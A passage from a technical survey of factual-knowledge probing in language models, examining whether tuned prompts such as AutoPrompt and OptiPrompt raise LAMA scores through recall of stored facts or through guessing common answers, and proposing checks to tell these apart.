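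The workplaces are also easier to guess than the birthplaces. Easy facts, which models fitted only to the tuning data can predict, make up 27% of the work-location relation and 11% of the birthplace relation. If "was born in" did as well on easy and hard workplaces as it does on easy and hard birthplaces, it would score about 31%. The remaining nine points could come from the larger model, from better-known people or from cities associated with them. These estimates are rough because the two relations cover different people and the 21.1% comes from BERT-base.

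A direct test would use people whose birthplace and workplace are both on record. Let $s$ be the share who worked where they were born, $a$ the prompt's precision on those people and $b$ its precision on everyone else. Then

$$\text{P@1}=s\,a+(1-s)\,b$$

A score of 40% could arise with $s=0.67$, $a=0.6$ and $b=0$, where the prompt gets a workplace right only when it is also the birthplace. It could also arise with $s=0.4$, $a=0.6$ and $b=0.27$, where the model often names the right workplace for people who had moved away. If $b$ stayed high with every city equally common, the prompt would be drawing on some link between the person and the workplace, despite its wording. Cao and colleagues did not run this split, so their example shows that a prompt can score well without expressing the relation, but not how much of the score is due to overfitting.

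### Ranking the answer among words of its own type

The work-location case shows why it helps to separate recognising the kind of answer from recalling the fact. Cao and colleagues did this with the in-type rank, the position of the gold answer among candidates of the right type:

$$\text{in-type rank}(o)=1+\big|\{\,o'\in C_r : P(\text{blank}=o')>P(\text{blank}=o)\,\}\big|$$

Here $C_r$ is the set of candidates of the right type, such as cities. Suppose a model's top four words after "Dante was born in" are "Italy", "exile", "Rome" and "Florence", in that order. Florence has an overall rank of four and an in-type rank of two. If a new prompt moves "Italy" and "exile" below "Florence", the overall rank improves to two, but the in-type rank does not change because the model still ranks Rome above Florence.

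Adding ten example facts to each query had much the same effect across LAMA. Precision rose by almost six points (11.81% of answers went from wrong to right and 5.94% from right to wrong), but the gold answer's in-type rank rose, fell and stayed the same about equally often.

Counting rises and falls treats a move from 400th to 300th place the same as a move from second to first, so noise among facts that BERT never learned could hide a real improvement near the top. Cao and colleagues also reported the mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the rank, which gives most weight to the top places. Within the type, this average rose only from 0.491 to 0.494, so the examples evidently did little to help BERT choose among cities.

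Cao and colleagues reported this measure for added examples but not for mined or tuned prompts, where it would be just as useful. If "was born in" merely makes BERT name cities, the workplaces should have about the same in-type ranks as with "used to work in". A better in-type rank would not prove recall, because a prompt biased towards London raises London's rank among cities for everyone, including the people who did work there. The comparison therefore also needs a balanced test set.

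### One added word, and "bishop" every time

A prompt can keep its meaning and still overfit. LPAQA added "a" to LAMA's prompt for positions held, giving "[subject] has the position of a [blank]". The new prompt expresses the same relation, but the added word raised the share of "bishop" answers on BERT-base from 9.5% to 50.9%, when the true share is 27.3%.

Precision on this relation doubled, from 8.0% to 16.1%. If the model answered "bishop" for a random 50.9% of the subjects, it would be right on 0.509 × 27.3%, or 13.9%, of all the facts, which is most of the new score. Precision rose from 11.2% to 28.5% on the easy facts but stayed at 5.1% on the hard ones, which also suggests guessing.

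The article probably helps for grammatical reasons, because it makes a common noun that starts with a consonant more likely. Many of the relation's answers are religious offices, so any shift towards job titles of this kind will improve the results.

AutoPrompt's prompt for the same relation is "[subject] explorers voting municipal → consecrated [blank]", which always produces "bishop". Its precision is 27.2%, almost exactly the share of bishops in the test. It is thus a more extreme case of what the readable prompt does. Although it makes no sense as a sentence, its problem is easier to spot by reading, because "consecrated" suggests a bishop.

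In five of the six relations where AutoPrompt nearly always gives the most common tuning answer, the prompt's last word and that answer form a familiar phrase: "consecrated bishop", "acid jazz", "defensive midfielder", "electric piano" and "turned politician". In the sixth, the prompt ends in "succeeded" and the answer is IBM. Shin and colleagues barred gold objects from the prompts, but the search could get round this by finding the other half of a stock phrase. That would partly explain a mechanism that Zhong and colleagues called often obscure.

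### The same meaning can give very different scores

Requiring prompts to express the relation doesn't make the score reliable. In a 2022 study, Cao and colleagues tested each of 32 LAMA relations with at least five prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. On the relation between people and the languages they speak, BERT-large scored 3.90% with the worst prompt and 65.44% with the best. BART-large ranged from 0.22% to 71.94%.

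These are extreme cases, but averaged over the relations, BERT-large still scored 23.45% with the worst prompts and 46.73% with the best. That 23-point range is wider than OptiPrompt's gain over the hand-written prompts on BERT-base. LAMA's prompts scored 39.08% on these relations, so choosing the best paraphrase by its test score would add nearly eight points without learned vectors or nonsensical wording. Such a choice is itself a form of tuning, and it can select a prompt that scores well because of an incidental "a" as easily as one that states the relation clearly.

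The languages example mostly supports the lower-bound argument. A randomly initialized copy of BERT reached 28.2% when Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned it on the tuning facts for this relation. BERT-large's 65.44% is well above what those facts can predict by themselves, though names that sound French or Spanish may account for much of it. Its 3.90% with the worst prompt is below what a model would score by always giving one common language. That prompt must have kept BERT-large from giving answers it could otherwise give, so a low score from a prompt with the right meaning is poor evidence that the facts are missing.

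Cao and colleagues explained the variation with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The ordinary habits of written English, $L$, shape the training text $C$ and therefore the model $M$. The same habits shape the prompt $P$ that a researcher writes. The model and the prompt together produce the score $E$. (The full diagram also has a step where model and prompt combine, left out here.) A researcher comparing models wants the effect of $M$ on $E$, but there is a second route between them:

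$$M\leftarrow C\leftarrow L\rightarrow P\rightarrow E$$

A model may score well because it has stored more facts, or because the prompt happens to resemble sentences from its training text. Statisticians call the second effect a backdoor path, and Cao and colleagues named it prompt preference bias. When they changed the prompts, the ranking of four models changed in 31 of the 32 relations.

Their remedy is to average over many prompts $p$ and many ways $x$ of naming the subjects and objects, so that no single wording decides the result:

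$$P(E\mid do(M=m),\,R=r)=\sum_{p}\sum_{x}P(p,x)\,P(E\mid m,r,p,x)$$

The notation $do(M=m)$ means choosing the model by intervention, and $R=r$ fixes the relation. Nobody knows how often people would use each wording, so Cao and colleagues sampled wordings and weighted them equally. They then ranked eight models on 1,000 random selections of 20 relations. The most frequent overall ranking occurred in 5.5% of the runs when they used one random wording each time, and in 68.5% when they averaged over the sampled wordings.

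The steadier ranking is useful, but averaging noisy scores gives a steadier result whatever the scores measure. The average also measures how well a model responds to typical wordings, which is different from how much it has stored. A model that has stored a fact but gives it in answer to only one of five prompts would score one fifth for that fact.

Cao and colleagues left tuned prompts out of the diagram because tuning introduces further unknown correlations. One arises because tuning adds an arrow from the tuning facts to $P$, and the tuning facts share their common answers with the test facts. A score can rise through this path without the model using its stored facts. Averaging over several prompts tuned on the same facts would not block the path, because all of them could favour "bishop".

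### Changing the subject

The 2022 study also varied the subject's name. BERT-large gave Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America". It gave Berlin as the birthplace of "Einstein" but Vienna as the birthplace of "Albert Einstein". Cao and colleagues collected up to five names for each subject from Wikidata and counted how often a model gave the same answer for all of them. The average was below 40% for each of the four models.

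If the prompt expresses the relation and the model has stored the fact, using another name for the same subject should not change the answer. A changed answer could be due to the prompt or to the model, which may never have learned that Cathay is an old name for China. A prompt can also pass this test without expressing the relation, as the AutoPrompt string that always produces "bishop" does. A second test should therefore substitute people who held different positions and check that the answers change. Only a prompt that passes both tests is likely to be using the subject, though it may be using the subject's name instead of a stored fact.

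### Moving a prompt to another model

A prompt that works because of its meaning should also work on models it wasn't tuned on, while one that exploits a single network's quirks should fail on them. In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) tested this on 15 models released between 2018 and 2020. They kept only the 25,358 LAMA facts whose answers are in every model's vocabulary, which makes these scores higher than the earlier ones. Always giving a relation's most common test answer scores 26.91% on this set.

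They ran AutoPrompt on one model and tested the resulting prompts on the others. They also tried a mixed version, using BERT-base to generate candidate tokens and T5-large, which has a different architecture, to select among them.

| Model tested | Hand-written prompts | AutoPrompt, tuned on BERT-base | AutoPrompt, tuned on BERT-base and T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 34.82 | 50.09 | 41.13 |
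| BERT-large | 35.81 | 47.01 | 40.51 |
| RoBERTa-large | 31.63 | 37.79 | 38.63 |
| T5-large | 28.21 | 32.32 | 44.51 |
| GPT-2 | 7.23 | 4.70 | 10.19 |
| Average of all 15 | 22.00 | 26.87 | 29.48 |

The strings tuned on BERT-base beat the hand-written prompts by 15.3 points on BERT-base and by an average of 4.1 points on the other 14 models. Much of the gain is therefore specific to BERT, and BERT-large, which has the same design and training text, keeps most of it. The rest of the gain must rely on something the models share, such as ordinary English.

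OptiPrompt's vectors hardly transfer between separately trained models. A set tuned on BERT-base fell from 48.25% to 2.27% on RoBERTa-base. This drop doesn't show whether the vectors retrieved facts from BERT, because the same 768 numbers represent unrelated things in the two models. The vectors did transfer between RoBERTa-base and a smaller model distilled from it, where they still scored 39.86%, probably because the smaller model started with RoBERTa-base's vectors.

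Successful transfer is weak evidence of recall too. The phrase "consecrated bishop" appears in any model's English training text, so a prompt that always produces "bishop" might transfer well. Testing a prompt on another model can show whether it fits English or only one network, but not whether it fits the facts or only the benchmark's common answers. To test recall, researchers would have to repeat the transfer test on a dataset with balanced answers.

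Rakotonirina and colleagues also measured semantic association. They represented each prompt as a vector using fastText, a separate tool that gives similar vectors to words with similar uses. They then tested whether AutoPrompt's string for a relation was closer to the hand-written prompt for that relation than to the prompts for other relations. They expressed the difference as a $t$-score, where a higher score means a clearer match. The score was 5.3 for the strings tuned on BERT-base, 2.43 for T5-large and a non-significant 0.97 for a medium-sized GPT-2.

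Across their six ways of tuning, this score had a correlation above 0.9 with precision on the model used for tuning. This does not necessarily contradict the 2021 claim by Cao and colleagues that better prompts are not closer in meaning to the relation. The six points mostly compare one model with another, and AutoPrompt may work better on BERT in every respect. Cao and colleagues compared prompts for one relation on one model, and nobody has yet computed the overlap that way.

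Closeness in meaning did not predict transfer, either. The mixed strings transferred best, but their overlap score was 3.29, compared with 5.3 for BERT-base alone. For place of death, the mixed search found "[subject] teaches modelling frescoes downtown in [blank]", which reads almost like a sentence and has nothing to do with dying, though it does make clear that a town should come next.

### How models process unreadable prompts

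A tuned string could still work like a garbled sentence, with the model picking out the relation from a few relevant words. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) looked for signs of this inside two OPT models, left-to-right language models that Meta released in 2022. They compared human-written paraphrases, AutoPrompt strings and OptiPrompt vectors on the LAMA relations where each kind worked at least moderately well. On the larger model, which has 1.3 billion weights, the paraphrases scored 28.8%, the AutoPrompt strings 46.1% and the OptiPrompt vectors 58.0%.

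As measured by perplexity, AutoPrompt's strings were about 75 times less predictable to the larger model than the human prompts. Kervadec and colleagues also recorded which internal units each prompt activated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in activated units was 33 to 66 between two prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 between two prompts of different kinds. Units typical of human prompts responded to function words and inflected verbs, while those typical of OptiPrompt responded to code fragments and strings of symbols. Kervadec and colleagues tentatively concluded that only natural language uses a properly linguistic pathway.

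That conclusion rests on few units. In the larger model, only six were typical of human prompts and four were typical of AutoPrompt prompts. A different pathway could also still lead to the same stored fact. Kervadec and colleagues counted the models' higher confidence on tuned prompts in those prompts' favour, but a prompt that makes a model output "bishop" for every person would also produce confident answers. Their measurements make it unlikely that the model processes a tuned prompt as a paraphrase of the human one, but they don't show which of the extra correct answers were guesses.

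Later work found more meaning in such strings. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, searched for ten-token strings that make a model continue with a particular text. On Pythia-6.9B, they could delete at least one token from 73% of the strings without changing the output. The last token could almost never be deleted, and it usually formed a natural pair with the first word of the continuation, as "consecrated" does with "bishop". Some earlier tokens worked as keywords that a few near-synonyms could replace, such as "Iran" for "Tehran", while others were filler.

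Natural sentences behaved similarly. On average, 61% of their tokens were expendable, and the last one again mattered most. This weakens the case for a separate pathway, although Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, could still tell optimised prompts from natural ones by a small subset of a model's activations. The word just before the blank strongly influences the answer in any prompt, readable or not, which explains how one added article can matter so much.

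Newer models can also do well with fluent prompts that are irrelevant to the task. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for readable instructions about tone, ritual or persona, and rejected any that mentioned the task. Across seven reasoning and question-answering benchmarks, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% with these prompts and 68.0% with prompts from an optimiser that could describe the task. The irrelevant prompts were no closer in meaning to the tasks than random text.

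Stored knowledge is unlikely to explain that gain. The same model scored between 47% and 83% on school-level arithmetic problems with standard prompts, and 92% with an irrelevant one. A model of this size can solve most such problems, so it probably lost marks with the standard prompts because of the form of its answers, much as "used to work in" scored lower because it didn't produce a city. Batorski and colleagues also found irrelevant prompts that made the model choose option A on more than 99% of the questions in a hard science test, without telling it to.

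## Recognising gains that come from stored facts

A tuned prompt can also score higher because it retrieves stored facts that a worse prompt missed. Showing this requires evidence that the facts were in the model before the prompt was tuned, and the first papers on vector prompts offered little. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give much stronger evidence of storage, though they use other models and tests. In one of them, a colon makes the difference between near-perfect retrieval and none.

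### The claims of 2021 and one useful control

Two other groups tuned prompts as vectors at about the same time as Zhong and colleagues, and both interpreted their gains as recall of stored facts. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) introduced P-tuning in *GPT Understands, Too*. The method keeps the language model frozen and trains a small extra network to generate the prompt's vectors. It raised BERT-base's score on LAMA from 31.1% to 48.3%. It also raised the score of MegatronLM, a GPT-style model with 11 billion weights, from 23.1% to 64.2% on a version of LAMA with about 29,000 facts whose answers are in both BERT's and GPT's vocabularies. Liu and colleagues concluded that language models "capture far more knowledge than people previously believed".

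The P-tuning paper reported no random-model control and no correction for common answers. It mainly compared P-tuning with fine-tuning. On GPT-2 XL, P-tuning scored 54.4% and fine-tuning 44.9%, and the paper suggested that fine-tuning overwrites stored facts while a tuned prompt leaves them in place. The gap gives this some support, because fine-tuning should learn the common answers at least as well as a prompt does. But on BERT-base the scores were nearly equal, at 52.3% for P-tuning and 51.6% for fine-tuning, and the larger model may have been harder to fine-tune.

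MegatronLM's score is better evidence of stored knowledge. The facts Zhong and colleagues classed as easy make up 31% of LAMA. Even if the tuned prompts got all of them right, about 33 of the 64.2 points would have to come from hard facts, which is more than the hand-written prompts scored on all the facts. This estimate is rough because the test sets differ and averaging by relation gives easy facts more weight. The hand-written prompts were also a weak baseline for this model. A left-to-right model can't use the words after the blank, so "[subject] is [blank] citizen" becomes "[subject] is". Much of the 41-point gain probably came from replacing prompts that didn't ask the question properly.

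Qin and Eisner (2021), in *Learning How to Ask*, tuned a weighted mixture of vector prompts for each relation. Starting from LPAQA's mined sentences, they raised BERT-base's score from 34.1% to 48.8%, or to 50.7% when they also adjusted the prompt's vectors in BERT's deeper layers. Starting from random vectors, they raised it from 0.7% to 48.1%. They wrote, "We just had to find the right ways to ask". The result from random vectors shows that the mined wording was unnecessary, so the needed information must have come from the tuning facts. That information could be how to ask about the relation or which answers are common.

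In an appendix, Qin and Eisner report a control that divides the facts so that no object appears in more than one of the tuning, development and test sets. If French is an answer in the tuning set, it is not the answer for any test subject, so favouring French can only lower a prompt's test score.

| Model | Ordinary split, before and after tuning | Gain | No shared answers, before and after tuning | Gain |
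|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 34.1 → 50.7 | 16.6 | 18.9 → 23.0 | 4.1 |
| BERT-large | 39.4 → 51.6 | 12.2 | 23.8 → 27.0 | 3.2 |

On the new test facts, the gain for each model is about a quarter of its original size. These facts are harder, as the lower starting scores show, so there may be fewer stored facts to recover. But the gain also shrinks relative to the starting score, from 49% to 22% on BERT-base. Most of the original gain therefore seems to have depended on answers that the tuning and test facts shared.

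The remaining 4.1 points could overstate recall, because tuning still teaches the model what kind of word to produce, and copying the manufacturer from a product's name also works for new manufacturers. They could also understate it, because the prompts bias the model towards answers that are now always wrong, which may hide some facts it would otherwise retrieve. Like OptiPrompt's gain on hard facts, the result suggests that tuning improves recall somewhat, but by much less than the rise in headline scores.

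### The same facts through two wordings

Nobody has a list of the facts BERT stored. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, got round this problem by teaching a model invented facts. They generated 2,000 fictional pairs of countries and capitals and trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, in two stages:

1. Both copies learned the same 1,000 pairs. One copy saw them only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other saw them in five forms, including "Capital of A: B" and a question with its answer.
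2. Both copies then received identical training on the other 1,000 pairs, written only as statements. Each new fact came up about 11 times.

The test used 300 of the new facts. Only the first wording in the table had appeared in training.

| Wording | Trained first on statements only | Trained first on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |
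| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |

The first row shows that both copies stored the new facts, because they produce nearly every new capital when given the wording they learned it in. Guessing can't explain the second row, because each capital belongs to only one country, which leaves no common answer to learn, and the request contains no hint of the capital. The 0.0% means that the first copy failed to retrieve facts it had stored, and the score stayed at 0.0% when Jang and colleagues trained that copy on the new facts for four times as long.

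The first stage resembles prompt tuning because examples of other facts make a wording work on facts the model has never seen in that wording. The examples didn't have to be true. The second-row score was still 63.9% when the first stage paired each country with another country's capital, and it was 90.0% when the first stage taught currencies. The examples can't have produced these gains by supplying information about the answers.

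Unlike prompt tuning, the first stage changes the model's weights. Rewording the prompt is a closer parallel because it needs no extra training. In the copy that had seen only statements, changing "- Capital of X:" to "- Capital of X is" raised the score from 0.0% to 94.8%. This demonstrates the 2019 lower-bound argument on facts the model is known to have stored.

Jang and colleagues traced the failure to what they call the context state, the vector inside the network at the last position before the answer. While the model processed the failing list request, they replaced this vector with the one from "The capital of X is", which raised the score from 0.0% to 96.3%. To check whether the new vector had simply carried the answer, they also tried vectors from requests about a different country and about a currency, which raised the score to 95.1% and 94.6%. Neither of these vectors contains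 the capital of X, so the model must have supplied it from its own weights once it had X's name and a usable context state. A random vector of the same length restored nothing. Putting the list request's vector into the working request cut that request's score from 99.7% to 2.3%.

A single direction accounts for most of the effect. Subtracting the context state of "The value of X:" from that of "The value of X is" and adding the difference to the failing request raised its score to 92.1%. The same vector is used for every country, so it can't store 300 capitals. It's therefore plausible that a few tuned vectors could similarly help BERT recall many facts it already stores, although nobody has shown that OptiPrompt's vectors do this.

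The context state also matters during training. In another run, Jang and colleagues trained the model on the usual statements while shifting the state towards that of other request forms, then tested it without shifting the state. The score on "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4% to 94.3%, compared with 10.0% after random shifts.

These effects are probably larger than they would be in a normally trained model, because facts in real training text tend to appear in several wordings and a model may already have learned to respond to lists. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer model, scored 60.3% on the list request after training on statements alone.

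### Facts that current models store but don't produce

Three recent studies look for facts that models learned from ordinary text but fail to retrieve. They help show how often this happens, but none tunes a prompt or uses LAMA, so they can't show how many of the extra right answers from prompt tuning on LAMA were recalled. A wrong answer can't show that a fact is stored, so each study needed a different test for storage, and each test gives the model some help.

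Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether a model can rank answers that it doesn't produce. For each question they paired every correct answer $a$ with every plausible wrong one $\tilde a$ and calculated

$$K=\frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(a)>S(\tilde a)}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

Here $S$ is a score for an answer, taken either from the model's output probabilities or from a probe that reads the model's internal state after the question and answer. By this definition, the model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a higher $K$ than any output-based score.

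The study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question and added the right one by hand if it was missing. The probe beat every output-based score on all four relations in all three models, by 40% on average. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

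The test therefore supplies the answer and measures recognition. The probe itself might also have learned something from its 2,000 training questions. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the test, but a record label with many artists could still be a correct answer in both sets. Common answers can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gap also appeared on questions about spouses, and few people share a spouse. Spelling is another possible clue. The correct answers in the probe's training set all matched the dataset's spelling exactly, while the wrong ones came from deliberately erratic sampling. The answers added by hand also had the dataset's spelling.

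A name in the question can also help the probe find the answer. When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first. The filter for questions that contain their own answer did not remove this one because it contains only "Volvo", not the full name.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used a test that also works on closed models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the article's text up to the word that completes the fact, typically about 100 words. A fact counts as encoded if the model usually supplies the missing item, or usually answers a question placed after the same text. It counts as known only if the model usually answers all four questions about it without the text. Two of these questions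 ask for the object, and the other two give the object and ask for the subject.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the strongest models, encoded 95–98% of the facts. When they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that such models had encoded but didn't otherwise recall, and at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded.

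The passage never contains the answer, but it can narrow the options. Calderon and colleagues rejected facts that looked guessable, and Gemma 3 1B failed the encoding test on 85% of the rest, so the passages don't make the answers obvious. A stronger model may still infer more from the same text.

The definitions also widen the gap, because a model encodes a fact if it passes either of two tasks but knows it only if it answers all four questions correctly. Suppose a model had a 93% chance of passing each task or question, independently, and the passage made no difference. It would count as encoding 99.5% of the facts and knowing only 75%. Real failures tend to cluster on the same facts, which makes this effect smaller, but the gap between 95–98% and the recall rate still isn't an exact count of lost facts.

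Their most relevant result for prompt tuning is that they found no significant difference between questions close to the article's wording and natural rephrasings in any of 104 statistical tests. Performance depended instead on how well known the fact was and on the direction of the question. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from rarely viewed pages but directly recalled only 63.3% of those, compared with 99.5% and 84.6% for popular pages. Rewording a question may therefore recover far fewer facts from such models than it did from BERT-base, whose score on one relation rose from 31.4% to 51.1% when Liu and colleagues put the word "In" before the blank.

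Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions with answers of two or more tokens. Single-token answers don't qualify because the first token is the whole answer. LAMA's answers are all single tokens, so the method doesn't work on it.

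Even the first token of a longer answer is a large hint. Anyone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris. To separate recognition from hinting, Sok and colleagues ran a crossed-cue control. They took questions for which the correct answer's first token was not among the model's likely candidates, and paired those that asked for the same type of answer. For each question, the model continued once from the first token of the correct answer and once from the first token of the partner question's answer. The main comparison was limited to cases where, before the cue, the model assigned neither token more than about 2.7 times the probability of the other.

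Both cues changed most answers, so a changed answer is not a sign of knowledge. But the four models tested continued the correct start more confidently than the wrong one in 60–67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. If a model always favours the correct start when it recognises the answer and otherwise picks at random, those rates would mean that it recognised between a fifth and a third of the answers. Some of that may be association, since "Os" for Oslo is a more natural start than "Li" for Lisbon if the question is about someone with a Norwegian name. Using a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one doesn't remove such clues.

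Sok and colleagues also let the models reason aloud 16 times per question. On Llama 3.1 8B, at least one attempt was right for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all the model's errors. They describe this as the criterion Calderon and colleagues use to identify encoded facts, but Calderon and colleagues excluded reasoning from their encoding test because a model can reason its way to an answer it never stored. A model that is guessing is also more likely to be right at least once in 16 attempts than in a single attempt.

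### Recall and guesswork inside the model

A different approach is to examine how the model arrives at an answer. Saynova and colleagues built separate collections of examples for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, so that they could compare the internal processing behind each kind of prediction:

- For guesswork, they chose answers of the right type that did not recur among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases of the query.
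- For heuristics, they invented people and kept the model's consistent answers about them. The model can't have stored a fact about someone who doesn't exist, so an answer such as "South Korea" must come from the name or the prompt.
- For recall, they required correct and consistent answers about well-known subjects, with no sign that the name or the prompt had given the answer away.
- As a comparison, they used ordinary Wikipedia sentences whose next word states no fact.

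They then applied causal tracing, which measures how much each part of the network contributes to a prediction. The researcher scrambles the subject's representation, so that the predicted word $o$ becomes less likely, and then restores one internal state at a time. The indirect effect of a state is

$$\text{IE}=P(o\mid \text{subject scrambled, state restored})-P(o\mid \text{subject scrambled})$$

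When the model recalled a fact, the important states were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. When it guessed or used a heuristic, they were in the late layers, at the end of the prompt. Earlier work missed this difference because it treated every correct answer as recall. Of the 1,209 correct completions in the standard collection for GPT-2 XL, 510 probably relied on heuristics.

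Causal tracing could be applied to the answers that a tuned prompt newly gets right, to see which pattern they follow. The result would be evidence about the answers as a group, not about any single one, because Saynova and colleagues averaged over many examples. The middle-layer pattern doesn't prove recall, since it also appeared for the ordinary Wikipedia sentences. A second method, which follows how information moves between positions, did separate those sentences from recalled facts. BERT reads the text on both sides of the blank, so researchers would first have to check that the patterns hold for it.

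### Removing facts from the training text

The strongest evidence about what a model has stored comes from controlling its training data. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could state in Persian what it had learned in English. They took an English model with 572 million weights and continued its training on several versions of a Persian text, each with evidence for 500 chosen facts removed in a different way. The model then had to choose the right answer from five options. The wrong options were either close alternatives, such as other cities in the same region, or random answers to the same relation.

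| Persian training text | Share removed | Accuracy with close alternatives | Accuracy with random alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| Complete | 0% | 46.6 | 61.6 |
| Random sentences removed | 7.8% | 47.2 | 61.4 |
| Sentences with both subject and object removed | 0.6% | 40.0 | 54.2 |
| All sentences naming the subject removed | 8.5% | 32.4 | 42.4 |

Removing random sentences made almost no difference, so the 14-point fall in the last row comes from losing what the text said about the subjects, not from having less text. Oji and colleagues put the subjects' Persian names back in neutral sentences to test whether the model had merely become unfamiliar with the names, and accuracy fell further, to 28.0%.

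The fourth row suggests that searching a model's training data is an unreliable way to infer what it has learned. Deleting every sentence that states a fact removed less than half of the effect, probably because the model can connect a subject and an object across neighbouring sentences. The last column shows how much an easy test rewards guessing. With random alternatives, the model still chose correctly 42.4% of the time about subjects that no Persian sentence had mentioned. Some of that is knowledge carried over from English, but the model with no Persian training reached 31.4%, compared with 20% for picking at random.

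The same intervention could test the gains on LAMA. Researchers would train two copies of a BERT-sized model, one on the full text and one without any sentence that names a chosen set of subjects, then tune prompts on both with the same facts about other people and places. Unlike a network with random weights, the second copy would still have learned grammar and which names sound Italian, and it could still learn common answers from the prompt. If tuning improved its accuracy on the missing subjects, the improvement could not come from recall. Facts that the first copy missed with the hand-written prompt, and that only it got right after tuning, would be good candidates for stored facts that tuning had recovered. Counting them would underestimate the number recovered, because the second copy would guess some of the same answers correctly. Researchers would also need several training runs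 to rule out chance differences between the copies.

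## Reaching a verdict on one relation

Retraining a model without chosen facts is the most convincing of these tests, but it takes by far the most compute, so it makes sense to try the others first. Counting how many times the model gives each answer is often enough to show where a gain came from. The count has to cover one relation at a time, because the same tuning method can make BERT answer "midfielder" for nearly every athlete and also help it name the right region for a place.

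### The checks in order of cost

| Check | What it takes | What it can rule out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Count the answers | Saved predictions | Always giving the most common answer, if that would score far less than the prompt | Clues in names, word type |
| 2. Use typed scoring | Saved probabilities | Word type as the whole cause, if the lead survives | Common answers, clues in names |
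| 3. Remove the subject | One run per prompt | A helpful prompt bias, if the favoured answers are rare in the test | Bias that appears only with a subject |
| 4. Retest on balanced answers | One run per new fact | Common answers as the cause of any lead that remains | Clues in names |
| 5. Compare prompts on hard facts | Fitting a few models to the tuning facts | The regularities those models found | Clues BERT learned from its own training text |
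| 6. Tune again with shuffled objects | A new tuning run on the trained model | Answer frequencies, if the shuffled score is much lower | Clues in names, word type |
| 7. Remove facts from the training text | Training the model at least twice | Guessing, if only the copy that saw the facts improves | Which individual answers the model recalled |

Only the last check shows that the facts came from the training text. Each of the others rules out one rival explanation, so passing them all shows only that the gain is hard to explain by guessing.

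The first check should count the answers that tuning broke as well as those it fixed. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, did this for prompts that GPT-5 had rewritten. On 393 multiple-choice questions, 31 of GPT-4o-mini's answers changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong, a net gain of eight. For a factual probe, listing the newly right answers also helps. If nearly all of them are the same word, there is little need for a more demanding check.

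Typed scoring comes before the balanced retest because balancing the answers doesn't control for word type. On WIKI-UNI with RoBERTa-base, Wang and colleagues measured 8.4% for the hand-written prompts and 19.2% for P-tuning, and some of P-tuning's lead may come from word type.

For newer models, BEAR is a better balanced test than WIKI-UNI. Wiland and colleagues built it from 7,731 facts, with about the same number for each relation and one correct answer per fact. The test turns every candidate answer into a full sentence and checks whether the model assigns the true one the highest probability, so it works for generative models and for answers of any length. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) lists BEAR's balanced answers as one of its advantages over earlier probes.

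### Seven relations on BERT-base

Zhong and colleagues published enough results for every relation to carry out most of checks 1 and 5. In the table below, the random-model score is OptiPrompt's score on a BERT with random weights. The last two columns come from multiplying the published percentages by the numbers of easy and hard facts.

| Relation | Hand-written | OptiPrompt | Random model | Hard facts, hand-written → OptiPrompt | Extra right answers, easy | Extra right answers, hard |
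|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position played | 0.5 | 44.0 | 41.7 | 0.0 → 4.3 | 390 | 24 |
| Record label | 9.6 | 45.5 | 37.5 | 12.4 → 15.4 | 147 | 7 |
| Religion | 0.6 | 76.5 | 53.7 | 1.4 → 53.0 | 246 | 113 |
| Citizenship | 0.0 | 47.1 | 10.0 | 0.0 → 39.0 | 163 | 292 |
| Administrative location | 23.3 | 41.4 | 0.2 | 23.9 → 39.4 | 34 | 126 |
| Place of birth | 21.1 | 20.6 | 0.3 | 14.4 → 14.0 | −2 | −3 |
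| Capital of | 73.8 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 73.7 → 56.9 | −1 | −39 |

**Position played and record label** gain mostly from answer frequency. "Midfielder" is the answer to 397 of the 952 questions about position, and those 397 are exactly the easy facts. OptiPrompt got 395 of them right, but only 24 of the 555 questions with any other answer. Tuning did improve on the hand-written prompt, which was nearly useless here, but the model's answer still hardly depends on which player the question names.

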